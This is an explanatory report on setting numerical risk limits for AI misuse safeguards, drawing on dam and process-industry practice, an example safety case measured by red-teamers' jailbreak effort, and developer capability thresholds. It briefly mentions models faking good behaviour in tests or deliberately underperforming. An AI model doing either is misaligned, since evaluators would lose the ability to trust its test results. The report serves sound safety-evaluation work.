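Either safeguard alone would reduce the risk by a factor of only 20, leaving it at ten times the limit. Together they reduce it to half the limit. Two safeguards that each stopped 93 per cent of attempts would still be enough, since they would reduce the risk by a factor of 204, but two that each stopped 90 per cent would reduce it by a factor of only 100, short of the 200 required.

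The last row puts the calculation in a form the developer can check. Campos and colleagues define a key risk indicator as a measurable sign of danger, such as a test score, and a key control indicator as a measurable sign of how well the safeguards work. The developer sets thresholds for them in pairs, so that if the model reaches a given test score, its safeguards must meet a given standard. In the example, a test score that corresponds to a 1 in 10,000 chance of success would require each safeguard to let through no more than 7 per cent of attempts.

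Once the developer has fixed any two of the risk limit, the capability level and the strength of the safeguards, the third follows. Suppose a more capable model raised each attempt's chance of success to 1 in 2,000. The inherent risk would be 1 in 100, the factor by which the safeguards must reduce it would rise to 1,000, and each safeguard would have to stop about 97 per cent of attempts. If the developer could not improve on 95 per cent, it would have to keep the chance of success at or below 1 in 5,000. Campos and colleagues expect developers will commonly have to limit capability in this way, because they have few safeguards against the most serious risks and can more easily limit what a model can do.

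*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* recommends adding a safety margin because dangerous capabilities could appear unexpectedly. The example has a margin of two. A tenfold margin, which the Bureau of Reclamation has generally sought for major repairs, would require a factor of 2,000.

The developer can do most of this work before it finishes training the model. It can choose the limit, build the risk model, set the paired thresholds and predict which safeguards it will need. It then has to measure the finished model and look for dangers that the risk model missed. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) suggests that independent experts then audit the developer's calculations and that a regulator compare the results with limits set in advance. The same calculations can serve as evidence in a safety case.

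### Layers of protection in the process industries

Chemical plants and refineries choose safeguards by almost the same calculation, called layers of protection analysis. *SIL Allocation for Mitigation Safety Functions* (2025) explains that engineers multiply the frequency of the starting event by the probability that each protective layer fails, much as dam engineers do with the steps in an event tree. According to AIChE, the American professional body for chemical engineers, the method's first handbook, published in 2001, grew out of a 1997 conference on process safety.

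They compare the result with a target and, according to *Cyber LOPA* (2020), often add an automatic safety function just reliable enough to close any gap left by the existing layers. Suppose, with invented figures, that a tank begins to overfill once in ten years and that the operator misses the alarm one time in ten. Without further protection, the tank would overflow once in 100 years on average. If the target is once in 20,000 years, the plant must reduce that frequency by a further factor of 200. An automatic shut-off valve would achieve this if it failed no more than once in every 200 times it was needed. Primatech, a process-safety consultancy, gives the general rule that a layer's risk reduction factor is one divided by its probability of failure on demand.

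The international standard IEC 61508 sorts such safety functions into four safety integrity levels. Each level is a target for the probability of a dangerous failure. For functions that act only when needed, the ranges are as follows:

| Safety integrity level | Probability of failure when needed | Risk reduction factor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 10 to 100 |
| 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 100 to 1,000 |
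| 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 to 100,000 |

The shut-off valve belongs at level 2. Engineers first use the level to specify how reliable the valve must be. *Controls and Machine Protection Systems* (2016) says they should then use the same level as the criterion for judging whether the finished system is safe enough. Higher levels also require more rigorous development.

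The two AI safeguards in the running example each have a factor of 20, which is in the range for level 1, and their combined factor of 400 is in the range for level 2. *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) argues that engineers can set the required level for an AI system by the usual methods, because at that stage they treat any control system as a black box. Showing that the system meets the requirement is harder. *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (2022) reports that the software part of IEC 61508 does not recommend AI at level 2 or above, partly because AI can make a system's behaviour difficult to predict and verify. A developer that relied on a single AI classifier for the whole factor of 200 would therefore be using AI at a level where the standard advises against it.

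The multiplication is valid only if the layers fail independently. According to *Cyber LOPA*, engineers cannot assume this of a plant's control and safety systems once they account for cyberattacks, and the safeguards on an AI model constantly face deliberate attack.

The layers also have to cover every important route to the accident. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws on experience at the Large Hadron Collider, lists this among the conditions for effective protection, along with independence, the detection of hidden faults and a fast enough response. In the running example, suppose 1 per cent of the inherent risk came from thieves copying the model and running it on their own computers. Neither the classifier nor the account monitoring would reduce that risk, which alone would be 2 in 100,000 per year, twice the limit.

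### SaferAI's six steps

Process engineers have records of how often valves stick and operators miss alarms. An AI developer has to build up its estimate of inherent risk from much less evidence. Murray and colleagues at SaferAI divide the task into six steps, which they developed mainly for cyberattacks:

1. Choose the scenarios. Each combines a type of attacker, a target and a method. Their lists for cyberattacks gave 560 combinations, which they cut to a representative few using historical data, plausibility and the ways in which AI might help.
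2. Break each scenario into quantities that someone can estimate: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success at each stage, and the damage from a successful attack.
3. Estimate these quantities for a world without AI models, using past frequencies and incident reports.
4. Choose indicators of what a model can do. These are usually benchmarks, standard sets of test tasks. A suitable benchmark is relevant to the scenario, accepted by other researchers and hard enough that the best models still fail many of its tasks.
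5. Ask experts how the quantities would change with AI. They consider about five tasks of increasing difficulty and estimate, for example, how likely a criminal group would be to develop certain malware if that task were the hardest its model could solve.
6. Combine the estimates by simulation. A computer repeatedly draws a value for each quantity from the experts' ranges and calculates the total, which gives a range of possible risks.

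In the fifth step, each expert gives a best guess, a low value, a high value and a level of confidence. The experts discuss their answers and can then revise them. One scenario can take up to a month of part-time work, so SaferAI has also tried using language models to simulate the experts. The language models produced much lower estimates than the human experts of how useful a model able to solve every task in one hacking benchmark would be to attackers.

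The result might be that a model with a given test score has a stated probability of causing more than a stated amount of damage in a year. The developer then estimates how much of the total risk comes from each scenario and gives the scenario the same share of the limit. In the running example, a scenario that made up a quarter of the risk would get a limit of 1 in 400,000 per year. The developer calculates how much the risk from that scenario must be reduced and compares this with the measured performance of the safeguards. Koessler and colleagues describe a similar division of a limit for American rocket launches. Regulators once set separate limits of 30 in a million each for debris, toxic releases and blast, then replaced them with a single limit of 100 in a million, close to the sum of the three.

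Murray and colleagues did one small check on their baseline figures. They sent a cybersecurity expert twelve probabilities, three of which they had falsified, and the expert objected to all three. This shows that a careful reviewer can catch implausible numbers, but not that the other nine were right.

They also acknowledge that the method probably underestimates risk when rare events cause most of the damage, and they recommend modelling such events separately. Their choice of scenarios favours attacks that have happened before. They do not yet model how the chance of success affects the number of attackers, although more people may try an attack once it becomes easier. In the running example, if a more capable AI model doubled both the number of attempts and the chance of success, the inherent risk would rise fourfold, and the two safeguards would no longer be enough.

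### A calculation for cybercrime

Anterola and colleagues use a simplified version of this method to work out how much a model must be restricted. For each type of attack, they multiply the yearly number of attempts (N) by the probability of success (P) and the harm from each success (h). They subtract the harm that would occur without AI, then add up the results:

Added harm = Σ (N × P × h with AI − N × P × h without AI)

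They then scale the result for the way the developer releases the model:

Added harm under a release condition = s × added harm under public access

The factor s is 1 when anyone can use the model through the developer's public interface. It is below 1 if the developer restricts access and can be above 1 if the developer publishes the model's weights, the file of numbers that lets anyone run and modify the model. The baseline is a world without AI. Ziosi and colleagues warn that total risk can rise unnoticed if developers measure marginal risk against a baseline that keeps moving, a problem that a fixed baseline avoids.

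The calculation starts from an estimate, published in early 2026, that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year. Anterola and colleagues divide this total among ten types of attack. For ransomware against large companies, they assume 50,000 attempts a year, a 50 per cent success rate and $4 million of harm per success, or $100 billion in all. They then assume that a model as capable as Mythos Preview would add 10 per cent more attempts. They give these 5,000 extra attacks a success rate of 60 per cent, the model's result in the simulated network. That gives 3,000 extra successful attacks and $12 billion of added harm. The added harm under public access comes to $67.9 billion a year across all ten types.

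As a reference point they take $1 billion, a figure from California's SB 53, which counts property damage on that scale as catastrophic. To get below it, the developer would have to reduce exposure to about 1.5 per cent of the level under public access. This is a risk reduction factor of 68. The results for each release condition, with the reduction worked out from them, are:

| Release condition | Added harm per year | Reduction compared with public access |
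|---|---|---|
| Published weights | $135.8 billion | 0.5 (harm doubles) |
| Public access | $67.9 billion | 1 |
| Public access with safety filters | $39.3 billion | 1.7 |
| Vetted customers only | $0.32 billion | About 210 |
| Internal use only | Less than $0.01 billion | More than 6,700 |

On these figures, safety filters fall far short and vetting customers is more than enough. But Anterola and colleagues assumed the reductions in the table, and nobody has measured whether real filters or vetting achieve them. They also assumed the number of extra attempts, most of the success rates and the division among the ten types of attack, which they constructed to add up to $500 billion. They describe the 1.5 per cent as a target for auditors to test. That figure also depends on the global estimate, whose 90 per cent confidence range is $100 billion to $1 trillion. Across that range, the required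 factor runs from about 14 to 136.

About 73 per cent of the added harm comes from common crimes such as phishing and simple malware, not from the sophisticated intrusions tested on the simulated network. Under the same assumptions, a model that never completes the simulated attack still adds $49.9 billion of harm and has a required factor of about 50, so a much weaker model would need safeguards almost as strong. The calculation also leaves out AI's benefits to defenders, which may be greatest against common crimes. Even if those benefits cancelled out all of the added harm from common crimes, about $18 billion would remain, still far above $1 billion.

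The $1 billion reference is also only loosely comparable with the $67.9 billion estimate, because the Californian law refers to a single incident, while the estimate is a yearly total made up mostly of small crimes. Exceeding the reference therefore does not mean that the model would cause a catastrophe as the law defines it. Anterola and colleagues firmly conclude only that damage from public access would exceed the reference, which is true at both ends of the range for global damage.

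Their proposed trigger for stronger safeguards is based on a model's capability rather than on the dollar figures. A model crosses the threshold when tests show, with statistical confidence, that it can sometimes complete the simulated attack. The harm calculation helps explain why that ability matters and how strong the safeguards should be. For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues found too little evidence to propose any numerical threshold.

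### Using the number without obeying it

This limited use of the calculation follows Koessler and colleagues' advice that, while estimates remain unreliable, risk thresholds should inform decisions but not determine them. AI developers have little accident data, and nobody has a good understanding of why their systems fail. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports that there was still no consensus in September 2026 on the best way to model AI risks.

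When a company uses a risk threshold to help set its capability thresholds, Koessler and colleagues want it to also draw on expert judgement and established principles of safe design, such as having backups. American nuclear regulators similarly use their safety goals to decide on general requirements for power stations. A company can also compare its risk estimate directly with the risk threshold before a release. If the estimate is too high, the company might have to carry out further tests with outside evaluators, or inform its board or a regulator, who could have the power to stop the release.

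Campos and colleagues at SaferAI are stricter than Koessler and colleagues, because they define risk tolerance as a level that the developer commits not to exceed. Under Koessler and colleagues' approach, a company could leave a capability threshold unchanged even though its estimates suggested that the risk was too high, if it had good reason to distrust the estimates or if the capability had large benefits. That flexibility is sensible when the estimates are poor, but it also allows some of the self-serving judgement that a fixed limit was supposed to prevent. Touzet and colleagues find a partial answer in the nuclear, aviation, cybersecurity, financial and submarine sectors, which all combine probabilistic estimates with fixed requirements for certain dangers, so that safety does not depend on the estimates alone.

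The two approaches could lead to different decisions in the running example. The estimated residual risk is 5 in a million per year, half the limit. If that estimate could be off by a factor of ten, the true risk could be as high as 50 in a million, five times the limit. A strict rule applied to the central estimate would allow the release. A developer following Koessler and colleagues could treat the same result as a reason to test the safeguards further or to start with a smaller group of users.

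## A safety case that carries a number through to misuse safeguards

Engineers can estimate a shut-off valve's failure rate from past records. An AI safeguard is harder to describe with a single rate, because a user blocked by a classifier can try again. The same user may get nothing from the model in an hour but everything after a month of trying. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) therefore measures safeguards by the effort needed to get past them and converts that effort into an estimate of risk. It is the fullest published example of a safety case that connects a numerical limit to a particular set of AI safeguards, though it is a proposal about a hypothetical developer rather than a record of a real assessment.

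The developer wants to offer an AI assistant to the public through its own interface. Its tests show that the assistant, without safeguards, could give real help to someone attempting large-scale harm. The developer therefore has to argue that its safeguards bring the risk down to that of a less capable system, rather than that the model lacks the dangerous abilities, as in the example from Buhl and colleagues. The top claim of the case is that the expected harm stays below a threshold T, which could be a number of deaths or a sum of money per year. If the developer's policy describes risk levels only in words, it must first put numbers on them. The paper leaves the value of T open.

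The case covers one kind of attacker, a "novice" with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. A misuse attempt counts only if the novice works on it for more than two weeks. The formulas concern an attempt to make a dangerous pathogen, but the method is meant for other harms too.

The developer trains the assistant to refuse dangerous requests and runs classifiers on the requests and the answers. It checks users' identities, bans accounts that keep making suspicious requests, and reports the worst cases to the authorities. It also pays people who report jailbreaks (ways of getting past the safeguards). Every 24 hours, it retrains the assistant and the classifiers to block known jailbreaks.

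### Measuring safeguards by effort

Specialists first write a set of harmful requests that represents the help a novice would want at each stage of an attempt. Testers, known as a red team, then try to get the assistant to fulfil them. The developer scores each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for an answer as helpful as the assistant would give without safeguards. Each tester's results form a curve relating the time spent getting past the safeguards to the number of requests fulfilled. The developer combines the curves and extends the trend beyond the test period.

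The shape of a curve matters as well as its end point. In a hypothetical example, two testers each take 42 hours to fulfil 30 requests. One works steadily, taking 1.4 hours per request. The other fulfils none for 40 hours, then finds a method that works on every request and fulfils all 30 in the next two hours. If the second tester's method became public, other users could skip the first 40 hours.

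Banning testers' accounts during the main test would leave them less time to look for weaknesses, so the developer instead tells them when it would have banned them and adds a penalty to their recorded time. A separate team measures how long it takes to get a new account past the identity checks, and experts adjust the result for illegal methods that the team can't use. If replacing an account took 20 hours (also invented) and a tester would have lost three accounts, the developer would add 60 hours.

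The developer also adjusts the daily retraining for the test. A real novice who found a jailbreak might use it for only a few requests before the next update blocked it, but a tester could run through the whole list in an afternoon. The developer therefore retrains after every three fulfilled requests or every 24 hours, whichever comes first. The hypothetical experts judge that a novice would gain nothing from more than three answers a day.

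### From effort to risk

The second half of the method is the uplift model, where uplift means the risk that the assistant adds. It needs a time-cost curve, which gives the chance that an attempt succeeds after a given amount of time, and a distribution of how long novices persist before they give up. The risk is then:

Risk = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here *a* is the number of attempts per year, *D* is the average harm from a success, *p(t)* is the chance of success after time *t*, and *f(t)* describes how many novices persist for that long. The integral gives the average chance of success across all novices, from those who soon lose interest to those who carry on for a year.

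The developer calculates this risk for a world without the assistant, for the assistant without safeguards, and for the assistant with them. Threat specialists estimate the time-cost curve for the first case, and use the results of capability tests to estimate it for the second. (The paper's printed formula for the first case contains the curve for the second, apparently by mistake.) For the third case, the developer adds the time that novices would lose to the safeguards:

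p with safeguards (r/Q + E(r)) = p without safeguards (r/Q)

*Q* is the number of requests a novice would make per day without safeguards, so *r* requests would take *r/Q* days. *E(r)* is the extra time needed to get past the safeguards for those requests, taken from the red team's curves. In this model, safeguards slow novices down but do not otherwise change what they can achieve. The final result is the risk with the safeguarded assistant minus the risk without any assistant.

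All the figures in this example are invented. Twenty novices make an attempt each year, a success kills 1,000 people, and T is 0.25 added deaths per year. For every month of useful work, novices spend three months getting past the safeguards. A novice who persists for a year therefore gets only as far as one who worked for three months without safeguards.

| How long the novice persists | Novices per year | Chance of success without the assistant | With the assistant, no safeguards | With the assistant and safeguards |
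|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 10 | 0 | 1 in 100,000 | 0 |
| 4 months | 8 | 0 | 20 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 12 months | 2 | 4 in 100,000 | 100 in 100,000 | 10 in 100,000 |
| **Expected deaths per year** | | **0.08** | **3.7** | **0.28** |

The safeguards reduce the deaths the assistant adds from 3.62 a year to 0.20, a factor of 18. The limit required a factor of about 14.5. Making the work take four times as long is enough to achieve this reduction, because most novices give up before they get far.

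The result is sensitive to the length of the delay. If the work took only twice as long, and the chance of success without safeguards were 4 in 100,000 after two months and 40 in 100,000 after six, the assistant would add 1.04 deaths a year, more than four times the limit. The result is also sensitive to how long people persist. The two novices who carry on for a year account for about 70 per cent of the risk that remains with safeguards. If four novices carried on for a year and six stopped after four months, the assistant would add 0.30 deaths a year and the developer could not release it. Red-teaming can measure the delay but not how long real attackers would persist.

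### How good the inputs are

Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind the uplift model. They say some are false but all can be made conservative, so that any error would overstate the risk. For example, the model assumes that novices will make the same requests in the same order whether or not there are safeguards, and that the assistant affects the risk only by saving time.

The most doubtful assumption is that the number of attempts is fixed, which Murray and colleagues' method also assumes. Righetti (2025) argues in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* that this simplification could greatly underestimate the risk. In the invented example, if the assistant doubled the number of attempts to 40, the added risk would be 0.48 deaths a year, almost twice the limit.

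Righetti's report also illustrates how uncertain real inputs are. It estimates the risk that an individual or a very small group causes an epidemic, before any safeguards. If AI enabled another 10 per cent of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helped with planning, the yearly probability would rise from 0.15 per cent to about 1 per cent. Expected deaths would rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year, but the 90 per cent range for the higher figure runs from 1,200 to 305,000. Six subject experts and five experienced forecasters reviewed the model and produced similar median estimates with similarly wide ranges. Safeguards just strong enough for the central estimate would be too weak by a factor of about 20 if the true figure were at the top of the range.

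Experiments can narrow some of these ranges. For its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) compared non-experts who used AI models with others who had only the internet. The group with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan for a particular kind of virology experiment. That result covers only planning one step, while the uplift model requires the chance of completing the whole attempt. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) warns that the results of such trials also depend on who takes part, how long they have and which tasks they attempt, and that people often apply the results without knowing where these assumptions fail. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) call for developers to run more of these studies. They argue that current evaluations concentrate on fixed benchmarks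 and red-teaming, when the important question is how much more harm a person could do with the model than with existing tools.

### The claims that carry the most weight

The safety case arranges the evidence under a tree of claims, in which the lower claims support the ones above. This is a condensed version, with the claims that carry the most weight in bold:

- The assistant does not add more than T to the risk.
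  - It could do so in only one way, by helping novices along one pathway to harm.
  - The added risk on that pathway stays below T as long as the developer keeps the safeguards in place and follows its policies.
    - **The developer corrects problems within a month of finding them.**
    - The evaluations do not understate the risk expected a month ahead.
      - **The test requests represent what novices would ask for.**
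      - The tested safeguards are no stronger than the ones in use.
      - **The testers are at least as able as novices, have the same resources and want to succeed.**
      - **The model behaves in the test as it does in use.**
      - The estimates for bans and the inputs to the uplift model are conservative.
    - The risk expected a month ahead is below T.
  - The developer keeps the safeguards in place for as long as the assistant is available.

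If the requests miss a kind of help that the safeguards handle badly, the estimated delay will be too long and every later figure will be too low. The example's only evidence for this claim is expert judgement. The paper recommends that the requests cover each stage of an attempt in realistic proportions, and that the team building the safeguards not see them. If some requests are too dangerous to show to testers, the developer can use milder substitutes but must show that the safeguards treat both the same way. Testers may start with the easiest requests, which is conservative because a real novice would need answers in a particular order.

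The developer has more control over the quality of its testers. It hires people with a record of getting past safeguards, pays bonuses for success and drops those who do much worse than their colleagues. Testers may not own shares in the company, because they would then gain from a release. But the claim compares one tester with one novice, and a public assistant may have millions of users. One of those users could find a jailbreak that every tester missed and publish it, and novices would then need very little skill.

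The paper relies partly on research from 2024 for the claim that the model behaves the same way in the test. That research concluded that language models did not appear able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to pass safety testing. The conclusion was about the models of the time, so a developer would need new evidence for each more capable model.

The evidence for correction within a month is the weakest, because it consists of the developer's own policies. A promise to act quickly does not show that the developer can do so, or that it would withdraw a profitable product. Clymer and colleagues recommend that developers rehearse their response before release. Records of successful rehearsals would make it more credible that a developer could correct a problem within a month.

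### Keeping the case valid after release

The developer follows three policies. It tests the assistant before release and does not release it if the estimated risk is above T. It continues the tests for as long as the assistant is available, and lets the red team look for jailbreaks online and on black markets, as users could. If the developer predicts from the tests that the risk will exceed T, it has a month to strengthen the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restrict access.

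To check whether a month is short enough, Clymer and colleagues simulate a sudden failure. Novices start their attempts at random times, and on a chosen day a jailbreak makes every safeguard useless. Novices partway through an attempt then progress as fast as they would have without safeguards. The risk climbs gradually because even unobstructed attempts take time. In the published run, the risk takes three months to exceed T, so a developer that reacted within one month would have two months to spare.

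Both periods are illustrative, since the paper calls the one-month limit arbitrary and the three-month delay depends on the example's inputs. The simulation also assumes that news of the jailbreak does not encourage more people to try. In the invented example above, a complete failure of the safeguards would eventually raise the added risk to 3.62 deaths a year, more than 14 times the risk limit, so the main protection left would be how quickly the developer responds.

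The month also has to begin at the right moment. The policies require the developer to act before the risk exceeds T, but one line in the full claim tree starts the month only when the developer identifies a risk above T. Under that wording, the risk could stay above T for up to a month without the developer breaking the promise.

### What the example leaves out

The case covers only novices, so it needs a separate argument that the assistant would not add much to the danger from skilled people or well-funded groups. The hypothetical developer bases that argument on experts' reading of its capability tests. The argument could be hard to defend, because Righetti estimates that AI able to coach people through laboratory work would double the share of biologists with a doctorate and laboratory training who could make a virus, from about 20 to 40 per cent.

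The example also follows a single pathway to harm. When there are many, Clymer and colleagues suggest testing tasks that are especially easy or look especially harmless. If users can't get the assistant's help with those, they probably can't get it with the rest. The method works poorly when an attacker needs only a few answers or can do harm within days, because the developer would not have time to respond. Clymer and colleagues leave that problem to future work. This limitation could make the method unsuitable for some cyberattacks, including those for which Anterola and colleagues calculated the required reduction in harm.

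The method also doesn't cover models with published weights, since users can run them without the developer's classifiers, identity checks or bans, and the developer can't withdraw them. Clymer and colleagues say that developers of these models could instead argue that the models make society more resilient, for example by helping engineers find and repair flaws in critical software. In the uplift model, these benefits would lower the chance that an attempt succeeds or the harm it does. Developers can also remove dangerous material from the training data. In October 2026, AISI reported that this worked well for open-weight models of proteins, but that someone might restore the missing knowledge through further training.

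Clymer and colleagues call the uplift model a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters" but consider it more useful than no model. They also warn against making every estimate conservative. If the developer doubled each of five inputs to be safe, and the risk were proportional to each, the result would be 32 times too high. A method that often raised false alarms would impose needless costs on companies.

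### The UK institute's principles and later practice

Three of the paper's six authors worked at AISI, which had already published a general procedure for judging safeguards. The five steps in AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* match the parts of the example closely:

| AISI's step | What the hypothetical developer does |
|---|---|
| State what the safeguards must achieve and which attackers they must stop | Limits the added risk from novices to T |
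| List the safeguards, including those that control access and those that keep the others effective | Combines refusal training and classifiers with identity checks, bans, rewards for reported jailbreaks and daily retraining |
| Collect evidence that they work, with help from outsiders | Runs the red-team and ban tests |
| Plan regular reassessment | Tests continuously and allows a month for corrections |
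| Decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient | Uses the uplift model and writes the safety case |

The principles do not require a number. One of AISI's sample requirements says safeguards "must prevent users from being able to use the model" for malicious cyberattacks. Almost no safeguard would meet this requirement if it were read literally, because AISI had found weaknesses in every system it had tested by late 2025. Developers need to know how much resistance is enough. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* cites this need as its motivation and presents the uplift model as one way to set a pass mark.

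AISI measures effort in its own tests but does not convert it into risk. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies, a co-author of the paper, reports that the institute broke one model's safeguards in about ten minutes and needed more than seven hours for another model released six months later. Davies calls time "a pretty rough metric". Breaking the same model's safeguards could take about five hours for requests related to biological weapons and ten minutes for other harmful requests.

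Seven hours is a large improvement, but a novice in the safety case is willing to spend two weeks or more. AISI's testers are experts, and a novice might need far longer than they did. Still, if one successful jailbreak worked for every later request, a delay of this size would hardly change the time-cost curve. The safeguards would have to get most of their effect from bans and retraining, which force users to start again.

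Some of the evaluation method is already in use. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes tests in which red-teamers looked for a single approach that would work on eight harmful requests. An answer counted as a success if it scored at least half as well as one from a model without safeguards, and the red-teamers reported how long they had spent. This resembles the first half of Clymer and colleagues' method, although self-reported times are a weak basis for an effort curve.

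*AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, a commentary on four companies' protections against biological misuse, finds "decent evidence" that safeguards at OpenAI and especially Anthropic are fairly robust, but not a full and valid safety case. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, from the research organisation GovAI, reports that there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards are effective, and that current evaluations largely leave out access controls and monitoring after release. Clymer and colleagues' developer tests these parts separately or relies on them to keep the case valid. GovAI also recommends a separate assessment for each way a company offers a model, because the same model may have different safeguards on different platforms.

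Money is another measure of effort. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports tests by FAR.AI, a research organisation, of how much an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help from four leading models with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Two models withstood the tests, but the other two each failed for under $300, one-hundredth of the novice's budget in the safety case. If another developer included such models in its baseline, the world without its own assistant, it could meet T with weaker safeguards. Ziosi and colleagues describe this as the moving-baseline problem.

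## The view that safeguards should be attached to capability thresholds

Clymer and colleagues' hypothetical developer has to estimate how many people would attempt an attack and how long they would persist, neither of which it can learn by testing the model. On the second of the four views, a developer should base its decisions on what it can test. It lists dangerous abilities and the safeguards each one requires in advance, then tests every new model. If a model has one of the abilities, the developer adds the safeguards or holds the model back. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, traces the idea to METR's own 2023 proposal.

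### Why test for abilities

Before a model has harmed anyone, a developer can give it 100 hacking tasks, count how many it solves and have an outside evaluator repeat the test, but it cannot run a similar test of the chance that criminals will use the model to shut down a power grid next year. A count of solved tasks also leaves a company less room to choose a convenient figure than a risk estimate does. Righetti's estimate of deaths from AI-assisted epidemics, for example, was so uncertain that a company could find a figure within its range to suit almost any decision.

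Writing the rule early also has practical advantages. Engineers know which safeguards they will need and can start building them while the model is still in training. Outsiders can check whether the model reached the threshold and whether the company put the promised safeguards in place, even if they disagree about how many terrorists there are.

If a model clearly lacks an ability, nobody needs to estimate how often people would misuse that ability. This is true even if someone steals the model and bypasses its classifiers and account checks.

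HSE's inspectors similarly check precautions against recognised good practice instead of calculating the risk. In a passage that METR quotes, Microsoft defends qualitative capability thresholds as offering "important flexibility" while understanding of AI risk is still developing. That flexibility is in tension with the argument for fixing rules in advance, because a flexible rule binds a company less.

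### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cyber, and AI self-improvement. It addresses severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. OpenAI sets thresholds only for abilities that tests can track. It studies some others, including a model's ability to deliberately underperform in tests, because they could undermine the safeguards.

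Each kind of ability has a High and a Critical threshold. These are the ones for cyber, in condensed form:

| Level | What the model can do | What OpenAI requires |
|---|---|---|
| High | Remove the bottlenecks that limit the scale of cyberattacks, for example by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets" | Strong security; safeguards against misuse before outside release; safeguards against the model's own harmful actions before large-scale internal use |
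| Critical | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack from a general goal | A halt to further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard |

OpenAI first runs automated tests, with certain scores set in advance as warning signs. To approximate what a determined attacker could get from the model, it tests a version that almost never refuses and gives it the best tools available. The Safety Advisory Group, a group of company leaders, then decides whether the model has crossed a threshold, and can call for slower and more expensive tests. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European law, OpenAI adds that it has treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule out that they had crossed it, which provides a safety margin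 of unspecified size.

For a model over the threshold, staff write a second report. They list the ways severe harm could occur, the safeguards against each, the evidence that the safeguards work, and the residual risk. The advisory group considers whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone they designate, makes the final decision and accepts any residual risk. A board committee can review that decision, and the board can reverse it. OpenAI gives no figure for how much residual risk is acceptable.

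OpenAI may also relax its safeguards if another developer releases a similarly capable model without comparable ones. It must first judge that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, then announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer. A careless competitor can therefore lower OpenAI's standard, though not to the competitor's own level.

### Google DeepMind's thresholds

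Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. To set one, its staff trace the main ways a model could lead to severe harm, then identify the minimum abilities the model would need. The wording differs from OpenAI's. In the September 2025 version, a model reaches the threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons if its help to attackers with low to medium resources leads to additional "expected harm at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. The cyber threshold also depends on additional expected harm.

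Suppose, for example, that a model makes each attempt at a certain cyberattack 10 percentage points more likely to succeed, and each success costs $10 million. With 1,000 attempts a year, the model adds $1 billion of expected harm. With 50 attempts, it adds $50 million. The model's abilities are the same in both cases, so a test for OpenAI's threshold would give the same result. Under wording like Google DeepMind's, the model might cross the threshold only in the first case.

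Google DeepMind's thresholds are therefore closer to a limit on inherent risk. They relate more directly to harm, but the company would need estimates of attackers and damage to apply them strictly, and capability thresholds were supposed to make those estimates unnecessary.

Thresholds also create a problem because a model just below one is nearly as dangerous as a model just above it. The current version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, 3.1, partly addresses this. Google DeepMind (2025) explains in an updated announcement that it added tracked capability levels in some areas in April 2026. *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026) describes these as tiers below the company's red lines.

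Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) applies both sets of levels to a recent model. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, it describes the threat modelling and then assesses the model against each set. It then covers external testing and whether the model recognised tests or deliberately underperformed in them.

Google DeepMind decides whether to accept residual risk through what it calls explicit determinations of risk acceptability. When a model reaches a critical capability level, the company reviews a safety case before releasing the model externally. The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* considers the new version an improvement but objects that the company still relies on its own judgement and has little accountability to outsiders. The same criticism applies to OpenAI, whose executives appoint the advisory group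 and can make decisions without it.

### Below the threshold: the model is not able to do it

Capability thresholds lead to two kinds of safety case. For a model below the threshold, the developer argues that it lacks the dangerous ability. *Safety case template for frontier AI*, by Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), several of them at AISI, provides a template for this argument. It breaks the main claim about cyber risk into smaller claims until test results can support each one. The table applies these steps to an invented example and adds the assumption behind each step.

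| Step | Invented example | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| State the main claim | The model poses no unacceptable cyber risk when anyone can use it | The developer has a standard for "unacceptable" |
| List the risk models: who could attack what, and how | A novice uses the model to break into a water company's control system | The list includes every serious route to harm |
| Choose proxy tasks, safe exercises that stand in for the attack | 30 exercises in breaking into copies of industrial software | A model that could enable the attack could also solve many of the exercises |
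| Define the test conditions | The model has hacking tools, does not refuse, and gets ten tries at each exercise | Real attackers could not get much more out of the model |
| Compare the results with a pass mark | The model solves 2 of the 30; the developer had decided that 10 would be a cause for concern | The model did its best |

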